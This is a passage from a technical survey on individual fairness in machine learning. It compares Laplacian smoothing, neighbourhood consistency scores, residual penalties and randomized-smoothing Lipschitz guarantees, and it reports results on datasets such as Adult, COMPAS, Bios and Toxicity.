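The first experiment compared smoothing with a global bound on a small task. Petersen and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,961 words to tell positive words from negative ones. Names have no sentiment, but the network also scored them, and its average scores differed between names common among white people and names common among African American people. The test set had 663 ordinary words and 94 names. The researchers built the metric from a list of popular baby names so that it ignored the ways names typically differ.

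Projecting the scores onto the global bound took seven minutes, while the closed-form solution took less than a tenth of a second. At equal accuracy, smoothing gave the names more uniform scores and left a smaller gap between the two ethnic groups. The unnormalized Laplacian made the names' scores more uniform overall, but the normalized one narrowed the gap between groups more. Petersen and colleagues attribute this to the unnormalized version giving extra weight to crowded regions, which can leave the scores of less typical names almost unchanged.

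They then checked which global constraints the smoothed scores violated. With L = 2.25, the projection satisfied every constraint, with 89.4% accuracy. Smoothing kept accuracy at 95% but violated many constraints, almost all between words at least 6 apart. Nearly all pairs of names were closer than that, and no pair of names violated the bound.

This is good evidence that constraints on distant pairs reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they contribute nothing to fairness, because the experiment measured fairness only among names. The 757 words and names form 286,146 pairs, of which only 4,371, about 1.5%, are pairs of names. A constraint between dissimilar words could therefore lower accuracy in this test but could do little to improve the measured fairness.

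The other two experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers at the time commonly adapted to classification tasks. In the Bios task, the model predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. Petersen and colleagues measured fairness by prediction consistency, here the share of biographies whose predicted occupation stays the same when names and gender pronouns are swapped. In the Toxicity task, the model flags abusive online comments. A prediction counts as consistent only if it stays the same whichever of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "asian", the comment contains.

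They compared smoothing with SenSeI, a method that trains a model to give similar outputs for inputs that are similar under the metric. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Method | Bios accuracy | Bios consistency | Toxicity accuracy | Toxicity consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without correction | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Smoothing, unnormalized | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
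| Smoothing, normalized | 83.4% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

On Bios, smoothing cut the share of inconsistent predictions from 5.8% to between 1.2% and 1.4% and lowered accuracy by one or two points. SenSeI lost less accuracy but was slightly less consistent. On Toxicity, smoothing did better than SenSeI on both accuracy and consistency, although SenSeI's consistency varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The two Laplacians performed about equally well.

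The design of these tests favoured smoothing. For Bios, Petersen and colleagues processed 39,343 biographies together with an altered copy of each, so the graph could link a biography directly to the copy they later used to check it. They did not mark the copies in the algorithm's input, but they had learned the metric from similar pairs of original and altered biographies. An employer using the method would have to generate such copies or rely on less exact matches among real applicants.

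The choice of weights mattered little. Setting θ to 0.0001 put the weight of every link above 0.9 in all three experiments, so the graphs were close to yes-or-no judgements of similarity. Speed was a bigger constraint. Even with the update rule, smoothing on a single processor thread took 76 minutes for the 78,686 texts in Bios and 3.4 hours for about 236,000 in Toxicity. The global projection was too slow to run on either dataset.

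### Penalties in training and diffusion on graphs

Later work has often moved the penalty into training, so that the model itself learns smoother scores. Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) did this in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, using logistic regression on records of 1,000 German credit applicants. They found that high prediction consistency can be misleading. A model without any penalty already gave the same answer for 94.0% of applicants when their recorded sex was changed, and the two penalized versions raised this only to 95.8% and 96.3%.

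Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on pairs of people whose true outcomes differ. It is the share of these pairs to whom a model gives the same prediction, minus the share for an unpenalized model. The penalized models gave the same prediction to about 30% of these pairs, only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points more than the unpenalized ones. However, the researchers set the similarity threshold so that all pairs counted, including very dissimilar ones. Supporters of a local rule would not expect or want many of those dissimilar pairs to get the same prediction.

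The penalty also changed who got credit. The models ranked applicants about as well as before, but the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants refused, rose from 52% to 76% in one version and 74% in the other. The false positive rate fell from 13% to about 5%. A likely reason is that smoothing pulled high scores toward the average while the cut-off stayed the same, so fewer people cleared it. A lender that smooths its scores but keeps its old cut-off can change its approval rate without meaning to.

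Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues also ran out of memory when they tried larger datasets. A full table of similarities for 30,488 bank customers has about 930 million entries. The threshold would avoid much of this memory use, because only the links between near neighbours would need to be stored.

Zhao and Ng compared several training methods on Adult, a dataset of 46,447 census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They counted a person as inconsistently treated if the residual exceeded 0.005. They tuned the Laplacian penalty to match SenSeI on this measure. It left 18.0% of people over the limit, with a balanced accuracy of 73.5%, while SenSeI left 19.4% over the limit, with a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. A related method, SenSR, reached 76.7% accuracy but left half of the people over the limit. Zhao and Ng's own penalty on the residual performed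 almost the same as the Laplacian penalty, but the Laplacian penalty often lost more accuracy than theirs in tasks where the model predicted an amount, such as a salary.

Another group of methods smooths scores by diffusion. Each round moves every score a small step toward its neighbours' scores, as heat spreads between connected objects, and more rounds have an effect similar to a larger λ. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used the same diffusion algorithm for both individual and group fairness. For individual fairness, they linked each person to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, or to everyone within a fixed radius. For group fairness, they added an artificial node for each group, linked it to all the group's members, and linked these nodes to each other. In the limit, this makes the groups' average scores equal.

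On three standard datasets, linking nearest neighbours lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points compared with logistic regression. The average residual fell by 4.5 points, and the gap in favourable decisions between groups fell by 13.2 points, more than with the graph designed for group fairness. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues attribute this to the nearest neighbours often coming from both groups. Linking everyone within a fixed radius helped less, probably because those neighbourhoods were smaller and less mixed.

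Their 99th-percentile measure of the Lipschitz constant fell by only 0.006 with nearest neighbours and 0.002 with a fixed radius. The second change was smaller than its margin of error, even though they had designed the fixed-radius graph specifically to lower this constant. The result fits the view of Petersen and colleagues that local smoothing has little effect on distant pairs, but it also means a firm cannot cite such smoothing as evidence of a global bound.

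Diffusion can also preserve a bias that follows the graph's structure. If most links join members of the same group, the difference between groups fades more slowly than differences within them. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the Laplacian that makes the difference between groups fade faster.

### When only some similar pairs are known

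All of these methods require information about which people are similar, and expert judgements are expensive. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small set of known similar pairs and extends it. It works with graph neural networks, which represent each item in a network using its own features and those of the items connected to it.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first trains the network with a Laplacian penalty on the similar pairs found so far. It then uses the resulting descriptions to predict which other pairs are probably similar, and adds the most likely ones to the similarity graph. In the tests, it ran for 15 rounds. The predictor alone almost always chose items that already had a known similar partner, so the algorithm also adds some links at random. With random links, between 42% and 62% of the items in the final similarity graph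 were not in it at the start.

Salganik and colleagues tested this on six networks, including scientific citations, Amazon purchases and the photo-sharing site Flickr. On a network of scientific co-authors, using only the known pairs cut the Laplacian penalty from 32,624 to 8,021, and expanding the graph cut it further to 2,780. But the F1 score dropped from 0.92 to 0.88 and then to 0.78. On Pubmed, a citation network, expanding the graph reduced the penalty only from 1,526 to 1,425 but did not reduce accuracy. On Cora, a small citation network, expanding the graph did slightly worse than using the known pairs alone.

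Random links bring back some of the problem that the local approach was meant to solve, because they pull together items that nobody has judged to be similar. On the co-author network, leaving out the random links raised the penalty to 5,141 but also raised the F1 score to 0.82. Salganik and colleagues also simulated the similarity judgements in these tests, calculating them from the items' features and hiding most of them, so the experiments show how well the algorithm recovers a known formula. Human judgements may be less regular and harder to extend.

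### Prompting a language model to be consistent

Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so an organisation could apply it to a large language model it can use but not retrain. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead put the fairness requirement into the model's instructions. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on 1,273 multiple-choice American medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset.

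They matched each question with the most similar other question and prompted the model to answer both together. It was instructed to pick out the decisive clinical facts, score each answer option, and give similar scores to similar cases. One pair described two women, aged 43 and 48, who developed jaundice after surgery. The model's response treated the age difference as irrelevant and correctly identified the anaesthetic as the cause in both cases. If a question appeared in several pairs and received conflicting answers, they used a second prompt to have the model reconsider.

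Accuracy rose from 68% with ordinary prompts to 84%. But Wang and colleagues did not measure fairness, and nothing in the procedure forces the model's scores to satisfy a Lipschitz bound. The new prompt also differed from the old one in several ways, so the improvement could come from seeing a related question, listing the clinical facts first, or taking a second look at conflicting answers. A direct test of fairness would change a patient's irrelevant details, as in the Bios experiment, and count how often the model's answer changed.

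## The case for matching each person to the average of their neighbours

A penalty on pairs shows which links in a similarity graph have large score differences, but not whose score is out of line. Comparing each person with the group's average shows both the person and the size of the gap. Take the lender with nine refused applicants at 0.45 and one approved applicant at 0.55, all similar to each other. If a refusal scores 0 and an approval scores 1, nine pairs have a score difference of 1, and all nine include the approved applicant. The average score is 0.1, so the approved applicant is 0.9 above it and each refused applicant is only 0.1 below. If the lender had refused one person and approved nine, the refused applicant would be 0.9 below the average and have an obvious complaint.

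Zhao and Ng argue that a fairness check should produce a result for each person. They also object that when each linked pair has its own limit, a few difficult pairs can force large changes to the whole model. Ben-David and colleagues also want evidence of harm to individuals, because a person could use it to challenge a decision and courts might be able to use it too.

### From situation testing to the consistency score

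Comparing a person with a group of similar people has a precedent in discrimination law. In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of testers who are alike except for a protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity, and compare how an employer or landlord treats them. *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) replaced the testers with past records. For a woman who was refused a loan, the method finds the k most similar women and the k most similar men, and compares the two groups' refusal rates. If the bank refused four of the five nearest women and one of the five nearest men, the difference is 0.6. A difference above some tolerance counts as evidence of discrimination.

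The result depends on k, the number of neighbours, and on the distance used to find them. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains that this distance should cover the attributes that can justify different treatment, such as genuine job requirements. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) uses 32 neighbours for a similar measure. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) still looks for women near the complainant's own record, but it looks for men near an estimate of what her record would be if she were a man. This matters if sex has affected the record itself, for instance through lower pay.

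Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, dropped the protected groups and compared each person with all of their nearest neighbours. Their consistency score is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i and the inner sum runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. A score of 1 means that every prediction equals the average of its neighbours. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias in models, includes the score with a default of five neighbours. An older page of the AIF360 documentation had the division by k outside the absolute value, which gives very different results. If everyone's prediction is 1 and k is 5, each person's term is |1 − 5| = 4 and the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, even though all the predictions are identical. The current formula gives 1.

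Because the consistency score ignores group membership, it can't show who is treated worse. Suppose five men and five women are all similar to each other, and a bank approves the men and refuses the women. Each person has the same result as four of the nine others, so everyone's consistency is 4/9. The method of Luong and colleagues would give every woman a difference of 1.

### Replacing one average with individual results

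The consistency score compares each person with the average of their neighbours, then averages those comparisons into a single number. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) criticized this approach in *Beyond Consistency*. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues pick out two of their concerns, that the averaging can obscure how individuals fare and that the result is sensitive to the underlying metric.

For yes-or-no decisions, person i's own consistency cᵢ is simply the share of neighbours who got the same decision. Waller and colleagues choose a threshold δ, such as 0.5, and summarize these values in two further ways:

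- The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people with cᵢ ≥ δ.
- The Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average of cᵢ over everyone, with values below δ counted as zero.

Two hypothetical lenders each have 100 applicants, with ten neighbours per applicant. At the first, every applicant has the same result as nine of their neighbours. At the second, 90 applicants match all their neighbours and ten match none. The average consistency is 0.9 at both, but with a threshold of δ = 0.5 the proportional score is 1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. The balanced score is 0.9 at both. It falls below the average consistency only when people under the threshold still match some of their neighbours.

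The number of neighbours can matter as much as the choice of summary. For the six loan applicants under the original cut-off, average consistency is 0.67 with one neighbour, 0.83 with two and 0.40 with five. With one neighbour, only the middle pair disagree. With five, each applicant is compared with everyone else on the list, and only two of those five got the same decision as the applicant. Waller and colleagues' dashboard, PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, lets users define similarity, compute five consistency measures, and look up any person alongside the most similar people in the data.

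### The residual and the training penalty

Waller and colleagues evaluate finished decisions. Zhao and Ng apply the same comparison to scores and also use it to train the model. They link people whose distance is at most τ, with Gaussian weights Wᵢⱼ like those of Petersen and colleagues, and they link each person to themselves with weight 1. Dividing each row by its total gives the averaging operator:

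Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Σₘ Wᵢₘ.

The residual of person i is then

Rᵢ = sᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The residual is negative when a person scores lower than comparable people and positive when they score higher. Zhao and Ng use its absolute value as the person's unfairness score. Their violation rate is the share of people whose unfairness score exceeds a tolerance ε.

In the main experiments, the average is almost a plain one, although closer neighbours are supposed to have more influence. With τ set to 5, the weight falls so slowly that a neighbour at distance 5 still has a weight of exp(−0.025), or about 0.975. On the Adult census data, a threshold of 5 links between 5% and 10% of the pairs in the training set. If the same holds in the test set of about 9,300 people, an average person has between 460 and 930 neighbours, compared with five in AIF360. Before measuring distances, Zhao and Ng remove the combinations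 of features along which the averages of protected groups differ, so two people can be close even if their original records differ in ways typical of their groups.

For training, they add λ times the average squared residual to the model's usual loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ² = (1/n) ‖(I − P)s‖².

The Laplacian penalty squares each difference between neighbours before adding them up. The residual penalty first adds up each person's differences from their neighbours and then squares that sum, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

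Squaring makes large residuals count for more, and Zhao and Ng also tested other exponents on a dataset of 10,000 employees' salaries. With λ = 1, a penalty on the plain average of the residuals left 7.6% of people above a tolerance of 0.05. Raising the exponent to 4 cut this to 2.2%, and a penalty that approximates the single largest residual cut it to 1.3%. Protecting the worst-placed people in this way made salary predictions less accurate overall, with the average error rising from 8,237 to 9,319 and then to 10,945.

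### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

For a score that represents a probability, there are two natural ways to define the neighbourhood average. Both look for the single probability q that is closest to the neighbours' scores, but they measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in opposite directions. If the divergence runs from each neighbour's score to q, the condition for a minimum is

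Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (sⱼ − q) = 0,

and since the weights sum to 1, q is the ordinary weighted average. If it runs from q to each neighbour's score, the condition becomes

log( q / (1 − q) ) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log( sⱼ / (1 − sⱼ) ),

so q is the probability whose log-odds equal the average of the neighbours' log-odds.

Averaging log-odds gives extreme scores more influence than ordinary averaging does. For equally weighted scores of 0.5 and 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.745, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so Zhao and Ng keep scores slightly away from those values. For the same unpenalized model on Adult, the average residual is 0.075 with ordinary averaging and 0.110 with log-odds. After training, the two versions perform about equally well, and Zhao and Ng conclude that encouraging agreement among neighbours matters more than the type of average.

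### From a bound on pairs to a bound on residuals

Suppose a local Lipschitz bound holds, so that |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair no farther apart than τ, and suppose P gives weight only to people within that distance. Zhao and Ng prove that no residual is then larger than Lτ.

Each row of P sums to 1, so sᵢ equals Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sᵢ. This turns the residual into a weighted average of differences:

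Rᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ).

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and each neighbour is at most τ away, so

|Rᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · Lτ = Lτ.

With L = 2 and τ = 0.15, for example, no residual can exceed 0.3. The same limit holds for log-odds averaging, because all the neighbours' scores lie within Lτ of sᵢ and the log-odds average falls between the lowest and highest of them.

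However, a small residual doesn't imply small differences between neighbours. Zhao and Ng illustrate this with examples in which a person scores 0.5, the neighbours are equally weighted, and the average leaves out the person's own score.

| Neighbours' scores | Residual | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
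| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

A person whose neighbours score 0 and 1 can match the neighbours' average exactly, even though one of those similar people is certain of the favourable outcome and the other has no chance of it. Zhao and Ng accept this because they want to find people whose scores depart from the general pattern around them.

Cancellation can also occur throughout a dataset. Suppose eleven applicants have qualifications of 0.45, 0.46 and so on up to 0.55, and their scores rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. Each applicant's neighbours are the people 0.01 away. The score rises ten times as fast as the qualification, which matches the largest ratio under the lender's original cut-off. But each of the nine applicants in the middle has one neighbour who scores 0.1 less and one who scores 0.1 more, so their residuals are zero. The same is true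 for a straight line of any slope, as long as the neighbours lie symmetrically. Only the two applicants at the ends have nonzero residuals, each of size 0.05 if they count themselves in the average, and the mean across all eleven is about 0.009.

The residuals at the ends are unavoidable. Within a connected group, the person with the highest score can match the average of their neighbours only if every neighbour also has that score, and the same argument then applies to those neighbours. So the residuals can all be zero only if, within each connected group, everyone has the same score.

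### People without neighbours

Each person is linked to themselves, so every row of P can sum to 1. If nobody else is within τ, the neighbourhood average is the person's own score and the residual is zero, however the model treats them. Zhao and Ng warn that such a zero is not evidence of fairness, and they report coverage, the share of people with at least one neighbour other than themselves.

Each person's link to themselves also shrinks residuals, most of all for people with few neighbours. With equal weights and m other neighbours, the residual is m/(m + 1) times the gap between the person's score and the average score of those neighbours. A gap of 0.4 gives a residual of 0.2 for someone with one neighbour and almost 0.4 for someone with a hundred. People with unusual records tend to have few neighbours, so they can look more fairly treated than they are.

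Coverage, the share of people with neighbours, was 98.5% on Adult and 99.7% on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants. On WHAS, a dataset of 481 heart attack patients used to predict survival, it was only 75% for one type of model and 73% for another. Including people without neighbours in the total lowers the violation rate. If 15% of all patients exceeded the tolerance and only 75% had neighbours, the rate among those with neighbours would be 20%.

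A wider threshold gives more people neighbours but makes the neighbours less similar. In the WHAS training data, raising the share of linked pairs from 5% to 25% cut the share of patients without neighbours from 10% to 3%. The C-index, which measures how often a model ranks two patients' risks in the right order, fell from 0.724 to 0.682. Choosing the k nearest people, as AIF360 does, gives everyone neighbours, but someone with an unusual record may have neighbours who aren't comparable.

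### Dependence on who else applies

A person's residual can change even if their own score does not. In the loan example, the refused applicant at 0.45 has a residual of −0.5, because the only other person within 0.15 got the loan. If the other person had never applied, the residual would be zero. If four more people with qualifications of 0.40 applied and the lender refused them all, the residual would shrink to about −0.17. But new applicants don't affect whether an existing pair violates the Lipschitz bound.

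A residual is weaker evidence in an individual complaint than a pair's violation of the bound, because calculating it requires the scores and weights of the whole neighbourhood. For applicants who arrive one at a time, Zhao and Ng suggest comparing each with a fixed reference population so that later applicants don't change the result, but someone still has to choose that population.

### Tests on income and reoffending

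Zhao and Ng also included iFlipper in their comparison on the Adult income task, where they tuned the penalties to match SenSeI's violation rate. iFlipper changes some of the training labels so that similar people's labels agree. The table adds a stricter tolerance of 0.001 and shows the iFlipper setting with the fewest violations.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Residual above 0.005 | Residual above 0.001 |
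|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| iFlipper | 74.8% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Residual penalty, probabilities | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Residual penalty, log-odds | 73.5% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The residual penalty has an advantage here, because the test measures the quantity that the penalty reduces. Zhao and Ng also ran SenSR and SenSeI with default settings but tried 13 strengths for each of the other penalties. They used a single split of the data.

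Direct differences between neighbours are a more independent test, because they can't cancel. Without a penalty, the scores of linked people on Adult differed by 0.262 on average. With the strongest residual penalty, using ordinary averages, this fell by 25% to 0.197. On COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending within two years, it fell by 68%, from 0.280 to 0.089. The penalty therefore reduces the differences themselves, as well as making them cancel. But the average residual fell much further, by 81% on Adult and by more than 99% on COMPAS. Residuals on Adult averaged 0.014 at the end, while linked people's scores still differed by almost 0.2. Some of this gap may arise because people with few neighbours tend to have small residuals and contribute few links to the average difference.

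The improvement on COMPAS also came with a larger drop in accuracy than on Adult. The AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, fell from 0.674 to 0.618 (chance is 0.5). On Adult, the AUC fell only from 0.877 to 0.874.

Zhao and Ng then applied Waller and colleagues' measures to the yes-or-no predictions. With five neighbours, the strongest penalty raised average consistency from 0.893 to 0.947 on Adult and from 0.880 to 0.990 on COMPAS. On Adult, it also roughly halved the share of people who had the same prediction as fewer than half their neighbours, from 8.6% to 4.4%. But the gap between the average and balanced scores shows that people in this group matched about 21% of their neighbours after the penalty, down from about 25% before it.

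The two measures often flagged different individuals. Zhao and Ng ranked people by residual and by Waller and colleagues' measure, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. For the unpenalized models with five neighbours and ordinary averaging, the correlation was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS. Across all the penalties and neighbourhood sizes they tried, it never exceeded 0.36 on Adult or 0.22 on COMPAS.

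They attribute this to the difference between scores and decisions. One person in the Adult dataset scored 0.9999 and had the same yes-or-no prediction as all five nearest neighbours, but had a larger residual than 99.7% of people. The neighbours' scores can be much lower and still fall on the same side of the cut-off. Two people with nearly equal scores can also fall on opposite sides of it. The size of the neighbourhoods probably matters too, because five people can differ considerably from the average of several hundred.

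Neither explanation fits Zhao and Ng's example of a person on Adult who had a tiny residual but disagreed with all five nearest neighbours. This person scored 0.038, far from a cut-off of 0.5, and their residual was in the lowest 0.01%. About 1.5% of people in that test set had residuals of zero because they had no neighbours within the threshold. Anyone in the lowest 0.01% must therefore also have had a residual of zero, most likely for the same reason. The corresponding example on COMPAS was in the lowest 0.14%, in a test set where 0.28% of people had no neighbours. Both residuals probably look perfectly consistent only because there was nobody to compare the person with.

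## When averaging over neighbours produces a Lipschitz bound

Averaging produces a Lipschitz bound when people who are close together average over nearly the same neighbours with nearly the same weights. This holds however erratic the original classifier is. Write P(x, z) for the weight that person x's average gives to person z, and s̄(x) = Σ P(x, z) s(z), summed over z, for the averaged score. If the original scores all lie between 0 and 1, then for any two people x and y

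|s̄(x) − s̄(y)| ≤ TV(x, y),

where TV(x, y) is the total variation distance between x's weights and y's weights.

To prove the bound, we write the difference as Σ [P(x, z) − P(y, z)] s(z). Each row of weights sums to 1, so the total extra weight that x gives to some people equals the total extra weight that y gives to others. Both totals equal TV(x, y). Multiplying the extra weights by scores between 0 and 1 cannot increase either total, so the difference lies between −TV(x, y) and TV(x, y). If the weights cover a continuous range of possible people, integrals replace the sums.

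The lemma's bound can't be tightened without knowing something about the classifier, because a classifier that gives 1 to everyone who gets more weight from x than from y, and 0 to everyone else, reaches it exactly. The lemma also follows from Dwork and colleagues' rule about processing a drawn outcome, where the outcome is a person drawn using x's weights and the processing is applying the original classifier to that person. A lender therefore has to check only that the weights satisfy TV(x, y) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair. If they do, the lender can retrain or replace its classifier and the averaged scores will still satisfy the Lipschitz bound.

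### Balls and Gaussian noise

Suppose a single qualification describes each applicant, and each average gives equal weight to every possible qualification within r of the applicant's own. Each average then covers an interval of length 2r. Two intervals whose centres are a distance δ apart overlap except for a stretch of length δ at each end. The total variation distance is therefore δ/(2r), and the global constant is at most 1/(2r). For this bound to equal 2, r must be 0.25.

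With m features and straight-line distance, the interval becomes a ball. Moving the ball a small distance δ adds a region whose volume is about δ times the cross-section through the centre. Dividing by the volume of the ball gives a constant of

V(m − 1) / (V(m) · r) ≈ 0.4 √m / r,

where V(m) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. The approximation is slightly low for one feature, where the exact value is 0.5/r, but it is very close for many. With 100 features the constant is 4.0/r, so L = 2 requires a radius of 2.0, eight times the radius for one feature.

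Gaussian weights fall off gradually and have no edge. If σ is the standard deviation in each feature, the total variation distance between the weights of two people a distance δ apart is 2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is at most δ/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 δ/σ. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so σ = 0.2 gives a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 in any number of dimensions. But differences across 100 features add up, so the average includes people just as far away as the ball does.

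| Weights | For L = 2 with one feature | Average distance to the people averaged | For L = 2 with 100 features | Average distance to the people averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal within a ball | r = 0.25 | 0.125 | r = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.2 | 0.16 | σ = 0.2 | 2.0 |

These averages run over every possible combination of features, whether or not anyone has it. This matters when there are many features. If 100 features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, two people are typically about 4.1 apart, and a ball of radius 2.0 around one of them contains fewer than one in a billion of the others. A lender could run its model on invented applicants inside that ball but would find no real ones there.

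For Gaussian noise, the October 2026 survey *Lipschitz Thinking* gives a sharper result, which also holds for every original classifier. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(s̄(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the maximum slope of the averaged score s̄(x) depends on its value. With σ = 0.2, the slope can reach 2 where the averaged score is 0.5, but only 0.13 where it is 0.01. Gaussian smoothing therefore protects people with very low chances more than the single constant suggests.

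### Noise fitted to a metric

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) turned this kind of averaging into a fairness method by adapting randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model change its answer. The original defence certified a distance within which the model's answer would not change, and that distance varied from input to input. Individual fairness requires the same limit for every input, so they had to prove new theorems.

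They use weighted metrics of the form

D(x, x') = ( Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p),

where i runs over the features and p ≥ 1. With p = 1 this is a weighted sum of the differences, and with p = 2 it is a weighted straight-line distance. The method adds random noise t to a person's features, runs the original model on the result, and records how often each outcome comes up. If the density of the noise is proportional to exp(−2D(0, t)), a form known as Laplace noise, the averaged model satisfies the Lipschitz bound with L = 1 under D, whatever the original model was. For another L, replace D with L · D.

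The proof compares the probability densities with which noise turns two people, x and x', into the same invented person z. By the triangle inequality, the distances from x and x' to z differ by at most D(x, x'). The constant that makes each density integrate to 1 is the same for both people and cancels, so the densities differ by a factor of at most c = exp(2D(x, x')). The probability of approval for x is therefore at most c times that for x'. The same limit applies to the probabilities of refusal, and both limits still hold when x and x' are swapped. Under these limits, the two approval probabilities are furthest apart when they are c/(c + 1) and 1/(c + 1), a gap of (c − 1)/(c + 1), which is never more than D(x, x').

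For p = 2, they proved that Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) in feature i also works, which agrees with the constant of 0.4/σ. Their proof covers yes-or-no decisions, but the total variation lemma extends it to any number of outcomes because it bounds the difference in the probability of every event.

When qualification is measured on a single scale, adding noise to an applicant's qualification has the same effect as adding noise to the threshold, as Zuo and Khalili do. The six loan applicants show how much the shape of the noise matters. All three averages below start from the lender's cut-off at 0.5 and guarantee L = 2.

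| Qualification | Cut-off | Ball, r = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Averaging over the ball gives exactly the projected scores. The Laplace average gives the two middle applicants nearly the same scores, but it lowers the strongest applicant's chance by a tenth and gives the weakest applicant a tenth, because Laplace noise makes large jumps more often.

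With many features, the Laplace recipe adds far more noise than necessary under straight-line distance. For L = 2 and 100 features, it moves people by an average of 25, compared with 2.0 for Gaussian noise. The proof covers the worst case, where the invented people lie directly in line with both applicants, but in 100 dimensions almost none do. The true Lipschitz constant of the averaged scores is at most about 0.16, so the recipe adds over ten times as much noise as a bound of 2 requires.

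### Tests on four datasets

The experiments in *Individual Fairness Revisited* used neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The networks used five numerical features to predict income in Adult, eight features to predict reoffending in COMPAS, and eight features to predict a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. In the fourth task, they detected epileptic seizures from 178 brain-activity readings taken over one second. Yeom and Fredrikson trained a logistic regression on each dataset and made the metric's weights proportional to its coefficients, with an average weight of 1. They also added noise while training the networks, which helps a network cope with noisy inputs later.

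With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks roughly matched or beat logistic regression on all four datasets. Laplace noise did worse, even for metrics with p = 1, where the Laplace guarantee cannot be tightened.

Only the seizure data could show whether smoothing preserves a complex model's advantage in accuracy. On the other three datasets, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5% of logistic regression's, so there was little advantage to lose. On the seizure data, the network reached 96.6% accuracy and logistic regression reached 82.2%. Gaussian smoothing kept the network within 0.2% of that 96.6% for p = 1 and p = 2. The paper does not report such a close match for the metric that takes the largest difference in any one feature. One likely reason is that, with m features, Gaussian noise has to be √m times wider to guarantee the same bound under that metric, or about 13 times wider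 for the 178 readings in the seizure data.

Accuracy overstates what a fair system would achieve, because calculating it involves applying another cut-off to the scores. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore also measured the average probability that the smoothed model gave to the correct outcome. This is the expected accuracy of a system that makes each decision at random, using the scores as probabilities.

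### The error from sampling

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly for a neural network, so they estimated it from 100,000 random draws per person. The estimated scores satisfy a slightly weaker guarantee. For a yes-or-no decision with n draws per person, the probability that a given pair exceeds the bound by more than ε is at most

4 exp(−nε²).

With n = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.00018. This guarantee applies to each pair separately, so among the 499,500 pairs in a group of 1,000 applicants, it allows for about 90 violations of more than 0.01. Raising the number of draws to about 191,000 per person would give a 99% chance of no such violation in any pair. The required number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a much larger population needs only slightly more draws per person.

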